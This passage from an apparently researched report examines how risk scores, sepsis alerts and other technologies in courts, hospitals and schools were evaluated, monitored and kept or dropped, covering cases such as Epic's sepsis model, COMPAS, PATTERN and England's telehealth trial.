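| Still in custody after the magistrate's hearing | No | 72.8% | 57.3% |
| Given cash bail by a judge, domestic violence cases only | Yes | 54.0% | 51.2% |

Most of the change therefore came from magistrates who never saw the score. Where judges did see it, their decisions hardly changed. Domestic violence cases are unusual, so judges may have used the score more in other cases. Judges had also been using a different risk assessment tool since 2011. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a county adopts its first such tool, as Redcross and colleagues note in their second report.

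The second report also found that judges' decisions matched the new tool's recommendations in 61 percent of cases. The tool did not necessarily influence all of those decisions. Judges consider a person's criminal record, and risk scores are partly based on it, so a judge who never read the tool's recommendation would still often agree with it.

The county released more people without a noticeable increase in missed court dates. New criminal charges were slightly more common than expected from the earlier trend, but the mix of cases had also changed. These results are encouraging for the reforms as a whole, though not for the tool by itself.

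### Virginia's judges and young defendants

Virginia has used risk scores in sentencing as well as in bail decisions. In 1994 its legislature set a goal of keeping 25 percent of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, to free space for violent offenders serving longer terms. From July 2002, courts across the state scored people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses. If the score was below a cutoff, the judge's worksheet showed a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, such as probation, which the judge could reject.

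Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first used the cutoff to test whether judges responded. People who scored just below it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Probation officers or prosecutors filled in the worksheets, so they could have adjusted some scores to get the recommendation they wanted. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this, as people on either side of the cutoff had similar ages, records and recommended sentences.

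A difference-in-differences analysis estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing people who were eligible for a score with people who were not, before and after the tool arrived. The share of eligible people whom judges sent to jail or prison did not change, and neither did the average sentence. This is consistent with the result at the cutoff, because judges had become more lenient toward people with the recommendation and harsher toward people without it.

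If the scores had helped judges choose whom to imprison, crime should have fallen even though the number of people in prison stayed the same. Instead, the share of eligible people with a new felony conviction within three years rose by about one percentage point, though this increase did not appear consistently in other versions of the analysis. Some versions gave weak evidence of fewer new charges after five or seven years, but sentences in those data also seemed slightly longer, which alone would have prevented some crimes. Trends for eligible and ineligible people had been similar before 2002, and the main results held with other comparison groups.

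Stevenson and Doleac think that judges' treatment of young people explains much of the result. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more past terms in jail or prison added only nine. Judges traditionally treat young defendants leniently because they consider them less responsible for their actions. Among people with the same score and recommended sentence, those under 23 were six to seven percentage points more likely than older people to avoid jail or prison. After the tool was introduced, young people's chance of going to jail or prison still rose by four percentage points relative to older people's. It would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the recommendations.

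The tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, but after its introduction, sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically, because they could point to it if someone they had treated leniently committed another crime.

Virginia had used its risk assessment tool for nonviolent offenders statewide for 17 years when Stevenson and Doleac first released their study. By then, courts in 28 states were using risk assessment at sentencing, and the two researchers described their study as the first evaluation of how it changed outcomes. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac 2024) again found no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

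### Why the simulated gains did not appear

The simplest reason is that judges did not make most of the exchanges that a simulation assumes. In Virginia, they followed the recommendation to avoid jail or prison in only 44 percent of cases, and they would have done so in some of those cases without a score. If judges made only one in ten of the 120 exchanges in the earlier example, there would be about five fewer arrests instead of 48. Most studies, including the randomized trial in Dane County, would be too small to detect that 2.4 percent fall.

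Judges may also refuse the exchanges that would prevent the most crime. Young people are among the most likely to reoffend, so a formula designed only to prevent crime would jail many of them. A simulation counts releasing a risky 19-year-old as a mistake, but the judge may know the risk and still think jail is wrong for someone that age. Stevenson and Doleac built their own measure of risk and found that it did not predict when judges departed from the official score. This suggests that judges were pursuing other aims rather than correcting the tool's errors.

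Crime is also hard to predict. Stevenson and Doleac's best predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. But the official score still separated higher-risk from lower-risk people, so weak prediction is only part of the explanation. Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether prison had made people more likely to reoffend, which would have cancelled out the benefit of locking up riskier people. They found that going to jail or prison reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

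Virginia is not a direct test of the New York simulation, because a sentence is also meant to punish, while a bail decision is mostly about risk. Good evidence also shows that judges make real errors when they set bail. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct, according to Courthouse News. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 percent of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Better decisions are therefore probably possible, as the simulation indicated. Reading the simulation as a forecast is a mistake, though, because that assumes judges who see a score will make those better decisions.

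A rule that takes the decision away from judges can change much more. Kentucky later released some people arrested for minor offenses automatically, without bail. Albright (2025) found in *No Money Bail, No Problems?* that the program reduced the total time people spent in jail before trial by 43 percent. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and new arrests by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Automatic release kept judges from drifting back to their old habits, but also from making exceptions for unusual cases.

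## Monitoring tools already in use

A hospital or court that missed its chance to run a trial can still monitor a tool in use for inaccuracy, errors and unequal treatment of groups, though monitoring has its own requirements.

Suppose a hospital has an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. To monitor the alert, the hospital needs a separate way to know which patients developed sepsis. It also needs the scores of patients who never triggered an alert, or it cannot count the cases the tool missed. Staff have to agree on a measure, because a nurse may care mostly about false alerts and a safety officer about missed cases. They should decide in advance what result would make them act. For example, they might switch the alert off if fewer than one in ten alerts is right for three months in a row. Somebody must also have the power to switch it off.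 If the vendor controls the formula, the computing department controls the settings and the doctors only tolerate the alerts, nobody may be responsible.

### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with Epic's record system and repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed the model from 405,000 patient encounters. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 Epic customers were using it in hundreds of hospitals by 2021.

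The University of Michigan, one of those customers, produced what its researchers described as the first independent validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. Karandeep Singh, an assistant professor there, chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning in the university's health system. He became curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The university's hospital was already running the model, so Singh's team had both the scores and the patients' records.

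The team's study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7 percent of them. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The hospital's alert went off at a score of 6, with these results:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
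| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sepsis model triggered alerts for 18 percent of hospital stays and caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. Any alert for an uncommon condition will produce many false alarms. But picking 18 percent of patients at random would have caught about 18 percent of the cases, or about 460, so the model caught less than twice as many as chance would have.

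Many of the correct alerts also came too late to matter or added nothing to what doctors already knew. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, and all but 183 of them received antibiotics on time anyway. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60 percent of the patients the model missed also received them on time, which leaves about 680 who did not. In total, roughly 870 patients did not get antibiotics on time, and the model flagged only 183 of them, about a fifth. The hospital's staff would have had to deal with 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients.

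*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) supports Michigan's result, with a combined AUC of 0.65 across three studies of the model. Accuracy varied considerably between hospitals, so a hospital cannot simply rely on another's figure. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

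### Epic's objections and the definition of sepsis

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It said their threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to flag more patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alerts. But Michigan's hospital used that threshold, and it was within Epic's recommended range. With a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases. The objection also does not apply to the AUC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds.

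Jercich reports that Epic also pointed to the 183 patients, whom it said doctors might otherwise have missed. That is a reasonable point in the model's favor if 38 alerts per patient is acceptable. Epic denied keeping the model secret, since hospital administrators can see the full formula and customers can look up its accuracy. The researchers complained that such documents are confidential and that no outside expert has reviewed them.

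Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic used cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes were an imprecise guide to who had sepsis.

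Respected clinical definitions of sepsis differ enough to change how well a model appears to perform. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three of them to 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The definition most common in research identified sepsis in 5,832 visits, the one used for public health surveillance in 3,881, and the one used to judge hospitals' quality in 2,366. The AUC of Epic's newer model was 0.89, 0.85 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A vendor could correctly cite the highest figure and a critic the lowest, so a hospital should settle on a definition before it looks at the results.

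### Reading the doctors' suspicions

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood tests, antibiotics or fluids, and these orders go into the patient's record. The first version of the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The alert would then give that doctor no new information.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, where the record system had stored the scores. The study calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

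| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any order suggesting that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of sepsis cases, doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. An early warning is most useful before those orders, but the model did no better than guessing at that stage.

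Some of the fall occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay, which makes sepsis harder for any model to predict. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and medical history but none of the doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they excluded predictions made after doctors' first orders. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Epic's use of doctors' orders therefore seems to account for part of the drop, and the difficulty of early prediction for much of the rest.

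### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, four years after the first. Epic trained it using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and each health system can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Hospitals had again deployed the model before its first large independent validation at several health systems, which appeared six months later.

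Epic's updated sepsis model performed much better than the old one in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's accuracy also depends less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected it, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found a larger drop, to 0.75, when they left out every score after the first order for a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis.

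False alerts remain the main problem. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients flagged did not develop sepsis. Michigan's figure was 87 percent, almost the same as in 2021, though the model now caught nearly twice the share of cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. The accuracy figures also leave out some of the sickest patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if a blood count is not yet available, and at Michigan 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had a usable score.

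A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When they judged the model by each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one, when they checked every hour whether the latest scores predicted sepsis within the next eight hours. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. But these hospitals used Epic's general version without retraining it, and the retrained version that Dutta and colleagues tested had an AUC of 0.84 on a similar eight-hour prediction task.

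Both Boston studies ran the model silently, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. This kept the model from influencing which patients were counted as having sepsis, which is hard to avoid once a tool is in use. A live alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the usual research definition of sepsis, the alert can make a patient more likely to meet it. Wong and colleagues studied live alerts and could not rule this out, but they found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version arrived. A hospital that has not yet switched a tool on can guard against this problem with little effort by running it silently for a few months first.

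### Did the alerts help patients?

None of these validation studies measured whether the alerts helped patients recover, and other evidence is mixed. After the 2021 study, Epic cited work at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Later that year Epic (2021) publicized an independent study in which the warning system led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. In that study, Tarabichi and colleagues randomized patients in an emergency department, where the warnings went to pharmacists as well as doctors. But Kamran and colleagues cite research by Burgin and colleagues that found patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner.

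These results are compatible with each other and with the poor AUC. An unreliable alert might still help in an emergency department where a pharmacist is ready to prepare the drugs, but have no effect on a ward where staff have learned to ignore it. A hospital cannot determine which is happening by monitoring the alert's accuracy.

### A health score that predicted cost

A tool can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs extra help from nurses and easier access to appointments. They often use a commercial risk score to choose the patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such score at a large academic hospital. The hospital provided the scores, the data behind them, and data on the patients'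 later health and spending.

Black patients at the score that automatically qualified them for the program had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients at the same score. The formula predicted how much each patient would cost, without using race, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Choosing equally sick patients of both races would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 18 to 47 percent.

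The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with illness, which the program was supposed to address. The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients of its own and found the same bias. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the disparity shrank by 84 percent, which is good evidence that predicting cost alone had caused it.

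### Two correct answers about COMPAS

Obermeyer and colleagues were able to show that cost was the wrong thing to predict. In the best-known dispute over a court tool, the two sides used the same records and calculated correctly, but still disagreed about whether the tool was fair.

In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool then sold by Northpointe, was biased against Black defendants. They used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to criminal records for the following two years. Among people who were not arrested again, the tool had rated 45 percent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

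Northpointe replied that Black and white defendants with the same rating were rearrested at similar rates. Among people rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again.

Both sets of figures are right. They differ because 51 percent of the Black defendants were rearrested, compared with 39 percent of the white defendants. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have different rearrest rates, and in each group a tool gives a high rating to 60 percent of the people who will be rearrested.

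| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and arrested again | 300 (60% of high ratings) | 180 (60% of high ratings) |
| Rated high risk but not arrested again | 200 (40% of the 500 not arrested) | 120 (17% of the 700 not arrested) |

A high rating is equally reliable in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But people in Group A who stay out of trouble are more than twice as likely to have a high rating, which is ProPublica's complaint. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this follows from an identity:

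false alarm rate = r ÷ (1 − r) × (1 − v) ÷ v × s

Here r is the group's rearrest rate, v is the share of people rated high who are rearrested, and s is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had rated high. If two groups have different r but the same v, their false alarm rates can be equal only if s differs, which means the tool misses a larger share of future rearrests in one group. An imperfect tool therefore cannot equalize v, s and the false alarm rate across groups with different r.

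More data would not settle which measure the court should use, because a judge has reason to care about what a score means, while a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has reason to care more about false alarms. The records are also flawed because they count arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same behavior, the difference in rearrest rates overstates the difference in conduct, and a score can look equally reliable for both races when it is not.

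### Errors in the federal prison tool

ProPublica had to ask for its data, but the First Step Act requires a yearly review of PATTERN, the federal prison tool that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend within three years of release. In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, and gave them the developers' data and code.

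They soon found mistakes, which the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes. Three of the published scoring scales had the wrong points, and one cutoff between risk levels was wrong. The data the developers had used to calculate the formula also contained errors. They had meant to count the programs each prisoner completed but had counted the programs each prisoner took part in. They had treated every day of work in the prison industries as a separate completed program. Prisoners who had finished both residential and nonresidential drug treatment got credit only for the nonresidential kind.

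Correcting the data changed 37 of the formula's 60 weights. To measure the effect, the consultants and the Bureau of Prisons separately rescored everyone in custody on one day in November 2020. About 11 percent of men and 10 percent of women moved to a different risk level. Among the men, 5,130 crossed the line between low and medium risk, which partly determines whether a prisoner can use credits toward earlier release. Compared with the corrected version, the old one had rated 2,793 of them too high and 2,337 too low.

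An accuracy check alone would probably have missed these errors. The AUC was 0.77 to 0.79 before the corrections and 0.75 to 0.79 after them. The consultants found the errors because they could read the code, which outsiders usually cannot do with a commercial tool.

The bureau fixed the scoring mistakes first and reassessed the 1,745 people whose risk levels those mistakes had affected. The new weights did not come until version 1.3, which the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) set out that December. The same review found mismatches that changing the formula could not fix. Staff had been filling in the scores by hand, and for more than 20 percent of prisoners the risk level they recorded differed from the one a computer calculated from the bureau's data.

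The review also tested whether people of different races with the same score reoffended at the same rate, and found significant differences in 28 of 48 tests. The tool for general reoffending overpredicted for Black women by 6 to 7 percent, relative to white women, and underpredicted for Native Americans by 12 to 15 percent. For Black men, the review found no significant difference among prisoners released in 2014 and 2015, but the tool overpredicted by 2 percent for those released in 2016 and 3 percent for those released in 2017. A single validation at launch would not have shown this trend. The consultants' fourth review for the National Institute of Justice appeared in August 2024.

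A 2021 analysis found that prisoners whose PATTERN scores fell during their sentence were less likely to reoffend than those whose scores rose. This does not establish that the courses and treatment that lower a score also prevent crime, because scores also fall as people get older, and prisoners who finish courses may already have decided to change their lives. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* examined how much of the change in scores came from age. Fully accounting for age would still not show whether PATTERN had reduced reoffending, and the Bureau of Prisons has used the tool throughout the federal prisons since January 2020, which leaves no unassessed group for comparison.

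## Whether the findings changed what was deployed

Governments sometimes decide a technology's future before its trial ends. For *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences*, Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) interviewed officials, researchers and local managers who had worked on three English pilot programs. One program randomly assigned people who needed social care to the usual services or to a personal budget for services of their choice. Less than a year after the trial began, a new minister, Ivan Lewis, announced that the budgets would become national policy. Councils then had to prepare to offer budgets to everyone while explaining to the control group why they could not have one yet.

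The telehealth trial was another of the three. Interviewees told Ettelt and colleagues that a key reason for running such a large randomized trial was to convince people who were resisting the technology. While the trial was running, the Department of Health also paid for a network that encouraged local health organizations to consider investing in telehealth, even though a fair trial assumes that nobody yet knows whether the technology works.

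### The telehealth headlines

In December 2011, before any of the research papers had appeared, the Department of Health published a short summary of the results, *Whole System Demonstrator Programme* (2011). It reported that telehealth, if used correctly, could reduce emergency admissions by 20 percent, days in hospital by 14 percent and mortality by 45 percent. It also announced a campaign, Three Million Lives, to bring telehealth and telecare to at least three million people. The department said this was neither a national target nor a guarantee. It formally launched the campaign the next month, along with an agreement with the industry (Digital Health, *3millionlives concordat signed*, 2012).

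The headline figures match those in the full paper, which came out in June 2012. But the summary left out the facts that made the researchers cautious. It did not mention that the gap in admissions arose mainly because admissions rose in the usual-care group. It also reported an 8 percent saving in hospital costs without mentioning that this figure excluded the cost of telehealth and could be due to chance.

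The department said it wanted to help "as many people as possible, as early as possible". That is a serious argument, because if telehealth did prevent 3.7 deaths a year per 100 patients, a six-month delay in reaching 100,000 patients would lead to about 1,850 more deaths. But the department could have published the researchers' draft, with its caveats, on the same day.

An editorial published with the paper said the results did not justify the campaign and the evidence was "essentially unchanged", according to Digital Health's *No evidence for 3millionlives roll-out* (2012). Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor who had studied similar programs, accused the department of cherry-picking. Steventon and colleagues replied that they had taken no part in how the department interpreted their findings.

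The government continued with its telehealth plans. The care services minister, Paul Burstow, said that officials were working with industry on cheaper ways to pay for telehealth. In November the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced that seven "pathfinder" areas would sign contracts allowing 100,000 people to benefit in 2013. The Department of Health and Social Care said companies would supply the equipment at no upfront cost.

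### What became of the three million

By September 2013 the pathfinder areas had 2,368 telehealth patients (Telecare Aware's *3ml pivots, Lancashire telecare turns?*, citing the magazine *GP*), about 2 percent of the year's goal of 100,000. Digital Health reported that NHS England, which had taken over the campaign in April, scrapped the pathfinder scheme that autumn and described the 100,000 as an ambition rather than a target. In September 2014 NHS England asked health leaders to support a successor, Technology Enabled Care Services, which would help local services buy, introduce and evaluate such technology (NHS England's *Sir Bruce calls for support for technology enabled care services programme* (2014)).

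It is hard to say how much the trial had to do with this. NHS England's official reasons were about delivery. Cashman, in *New technology can improve the health services delivered to millions of people*, said that NHS England had reviewed the campaign and changed its strategy because there was a significant risk of missing the 100,000 target. Another NHS England director said that some pathfinders had lost momentum when a reorganization of the health service moved key staff elsewhere, according to Digital Health's *3ML pathfinder programme under review*. However, the trade publication Building Better Healthcare's *Government ditches plan to roll out telehealth solutions to three million patients* relayed a newspaper report that attributed the change to fears that the plan would be expensive and largely ineffective.

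The evidence may have affected deployment by discouraging suppliers. Worcestershire, the only pathfinder to have asked for bids by early 2013, abandoned its tender because no supplier would share the financial risk on its terms. Telehealth had cost far more in the trial than it saved in hospital care, so a company whose payment depended on savings would have had good reason to refuse, though the bidders may have had other objections. Doctors could also cite the results, and Telecare Aware, which favors the technology, complained that medical magazines kept reminding readers of the poor cost-effectiveness figures.

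Some of the most important evidence came too late to affect deployment. The campaign that had promised fewer emergencies was already over in 2015, when Steventon and colleagues compared the telehealth patients with similar people outside the trial. They found slightly more emergency admissions among the telehealth patients, though chance could explain the difference.

### A risk score for every defendant

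Dane County's officials waited for their trial to finish enrolling people, but not for its results. On December 20, 2019, Clark-Bernhardt, a county policy manager, announced that starting January 3, staff would print the Public Safety Assessment for every eligible defendant in custody. The interim report from the Harvard group that ran the trial came out in August 2020, and the final summary, which reported a null result, came out in January 2024.

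The county had reasons to go ahead. Researchers had validated the tool elsewhere, nobody had found that it did harm, and the memo promised that a subcommittee would keep monitoring it. But universal use ended the comparison. If the county had continued its nearly free lottery until the final summary, and arrests had continued at the same rate, each group would have had about 7,350 cases instead of 2,800. The trial could then have detected a change of about two percentage points in the arrest rate instead of a little over three. It would still have been too small to detect a very small benefit, but the county would have learned more from it than from four years of printing scores for everyone.

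The final result does not seem to have prompted a quick decision. The council that oversees the county's justice reforms heard it in January 2024, but was on hiatus for over a year because it lacked staff. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports the null result and says the work contributes to "ongoing discussions", but mentions no decision to keep or drop the tool. A May 2025 leaflet says the tool "did not have an effect" in the county (Dane County Community Justice Council). In February 2026 Dane County (2026) announced a 12-month review of its pretrial system with outside experts, which gives it another chance to decide.

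The county has dropped a risk tool before, for reasons that did not require a trial. In 2012 it stopped using one called Compass because of concerns about racial bias and because it took too much work, according to Dane County Pretrial Services (2021).

### Why schools and police withdrew technology

Evidence of impact did not decide either of two well-known withdrawals in Los Angeles. One was a plan to give an iPad to each of the city's roughly 650,000 public school pupils. The school board approved the first contract in 2013. The superintendent, John Deasy, suspended the contract with Apple in August 2014, after released emails showed that he and a deputy had been in contact with Apple and Pearson, which supplied the lessons, before the bidding began. Federal agents later seized records, but prosecutors brought no charges. The program also had technical problems, including pupils getting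 around the security filters within weeks. Scandal and poor execution ended it before anyone had published a credible estimate of whether the iPads helped pupils learn.

The Los Angeles Police Department stopped using PredPol, software that predicted where crimes were likely to occur, in April 2020. The police chief, Michel Moore, cited the budget pressure of the pandemic. Activists had campaigned against the software for years, and in 2019 the department's inspector general could not determine from its records whether it had reduced crime. In the one favorable trial, published in 2015, George Mohler and colleagues, some of whom had founded the company that sold PredPol, reported that patrols guided by the software's method reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent. Dropping the software to save money would have been an odd choice if the department had believed that figure, but the founders'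 involvement and the inspector general's report both gave it reasons for doubt.

In the latest reversals, New York City and Los Angeles moved to restrict AI in classrooms around September 2026. Miami-Dade, by contrast, has given Gemini to its high school students. As Accelerate points out, there is hardly any research on which of these tools improve learning, so none of the three districts could have based its policy on a solid body of trials in American schools.

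Even so, the three policies are not equally reasonable. A district that restricts chatbots can lift the restriction next year, while one that hands them out may find them harder to take back. The trial in Türkiye also gives some reason to worry about students who practice with an unrestricted chatbot. But a district that restricts the tools loses their benefits if they help, as they did in Sierra Leone. Both kinds of district could learn more at little expense by choosing the schools exempt from the policy by lottery.

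### Do governments act on trials?

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up every suitable trial that the Behavioural Insights Team had run with American cities, which avoided picking cases to suit an argument. Between 2015 and 2019, the team had helped 30 cities run 73 randomized trials of small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice to people with unpaid traffic fines. The researchers then asked each city department whether it still used the new version.

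Cities had adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases. The result of the trial made surprisingly little difference:

- When the change appeared to do harm, cities adopted it 25 percent of the time.
- When it appeared to help but the effect was not statistically significant, they also adopted it 25 percent of the time.
- When it helped by a statistically significant amount, they adopted it 30 percent of the time.

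Cities adopted 38 percent of the changes whose effects were in the top third by size and 17 percent of those in the bottom third, but even this difference could be due to chance.

Whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter or email mattered far more. If it had, it adopted the change in 14 of 21 cases. If the trial had introduced a new message, the city adopted it in only 6 of 52 cases and sent nothing in the rest. The gap was 55 percentage points, while the academics and specialists whom the researchers asked to predict it expected 11. It was similar for emails, which cost almost nothing to send, and it remained when the researchers compared trials within the same city. They therefore attributed it mainly to inertia. Changing the wording of a letter that already goes out every month is easy, but sending a new one requires a person, a budget and a place in the routine.

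The cities were well placed to use the findings, because the changes were cheap, staff had helped design them, and the trials had taken place in the cities' own departments. Staff had not forgotten the findings either, since those who said they remembered the results were right in 14 of 15 cases. Yet the cities got only a third of the improvement they would have had by adopting everything that worked. When the researchers asked city employees what would help most, the employees chose a higher priority from their leaders and rated stronger evidence among the least helpful options.

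*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found more willingness to learn. In one experiment, Brazilian mayors and other local officials held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and gave up some of them to see the results of a study. They valued large studies more than small ones, and on average moved their beliefs toward the findings. In a second experiment, the researchers took 1,818 mayors who were coming to a convention and randomly invited about half to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited attended. Attending raised the chance that a mayor's town was sending such letters 15 to 24 months later by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32 percent.

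Most invited mayors did not attend, so 100 invitations led only about four more towns to send reminder letters. That is still a good return, because the session was short and the letters can bring in revenue for years. The two studies are reasonably consistent with each other. Some officials fail to act because they have not heard the evidence, and others have heard it but have no routine for acting on it. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalyzed the Brazilian data and estimated that the information was more likely to persuade towns that already sent some kind of letter, though they note another possible explanation.

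Neither study required officials to give up something expensive. The inertia that stopped American cities from adopting a useful letter would also tend to keep a useless record system or risk score running. A trial that finds no benefit is therefore harder to act on than one that finds a benefit, because the people who run the tool have to stop using something they already have staff, training and a contract for.

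### How late the evidence came

The table below gives the evidence lag for eleven deployments. Several starting dates are judgment calls, and earlier results may exist for some technologies. The two monitoring rows show the time to the first accuracy check, because that is the kind of evidence monitoring produced.

| Technology | Large-scale use began | First rigorous impact result | Design | Lag | What followed |
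|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI breast screening, Sweden | Not before the trial | 2026 (final) | Randomized trial | None | Evidence available for a national decision |
| Telehealth, England | January 2012 (campaign launch) | June 2012 | Randomized trial | 5 months | New goal of 100,000 users, dropped in 2013 |
| Public Safety Assessment, Dane County | January 2020 | August 2020 (interim), January 2024 (final) | Randomized trial | 7 months (interim), 4 years (final) | No decision in the council's 2024 review |
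| Laptops, Peru | 2009 | 2012 | Randomized trial | 3 years | Some control schools had received laptops from 2011 |
| Health apps, Germany | 2020 onward | Due 1–2 years after provisional listing | Company studies with a legal deadline | 1–2 years | 34 apps stayed, 16 left, 10 awaited a decision |
| AI scribes, United States | June 2023 | Late 2025 | Randomized trial and staged rollout | 2.5 years | About 800 clinicians at UW Health now use one |
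| Kaiser's deterioration alert | August 2016 | November 2020 | Staged rollout | 4 years | Already in all the hospitals |
| Electronic health records, United States | 2011 (first federal payments) | 2018 | Natural experiment | 7 years | Subsidies already spent on adoption |
| Sentencing risk score, Virginia | 2002 | 2019 | Natural experiment | 17 years | Still in use when the result appeared |
| Epic's first sepsis model | 2018 | None from monitoring | Monitoring | 3 years to accuracy check | New version in 2022 |
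| Federal prison risk tool | January 2020 | None from monitoring | Monitoring | 1 year to accuracy check | Officials corrected the scores |

The table covers only technologies that somebody studied, because one that was never evaluated has no lag to record, so the typical lag across all school, hospital and court technology is probably longer than in the table. Famous failures also attract more attention than products that buyers quietly stopped renewing. The ranking that follows is a judgment about a handful of cases, and a few more could change it.

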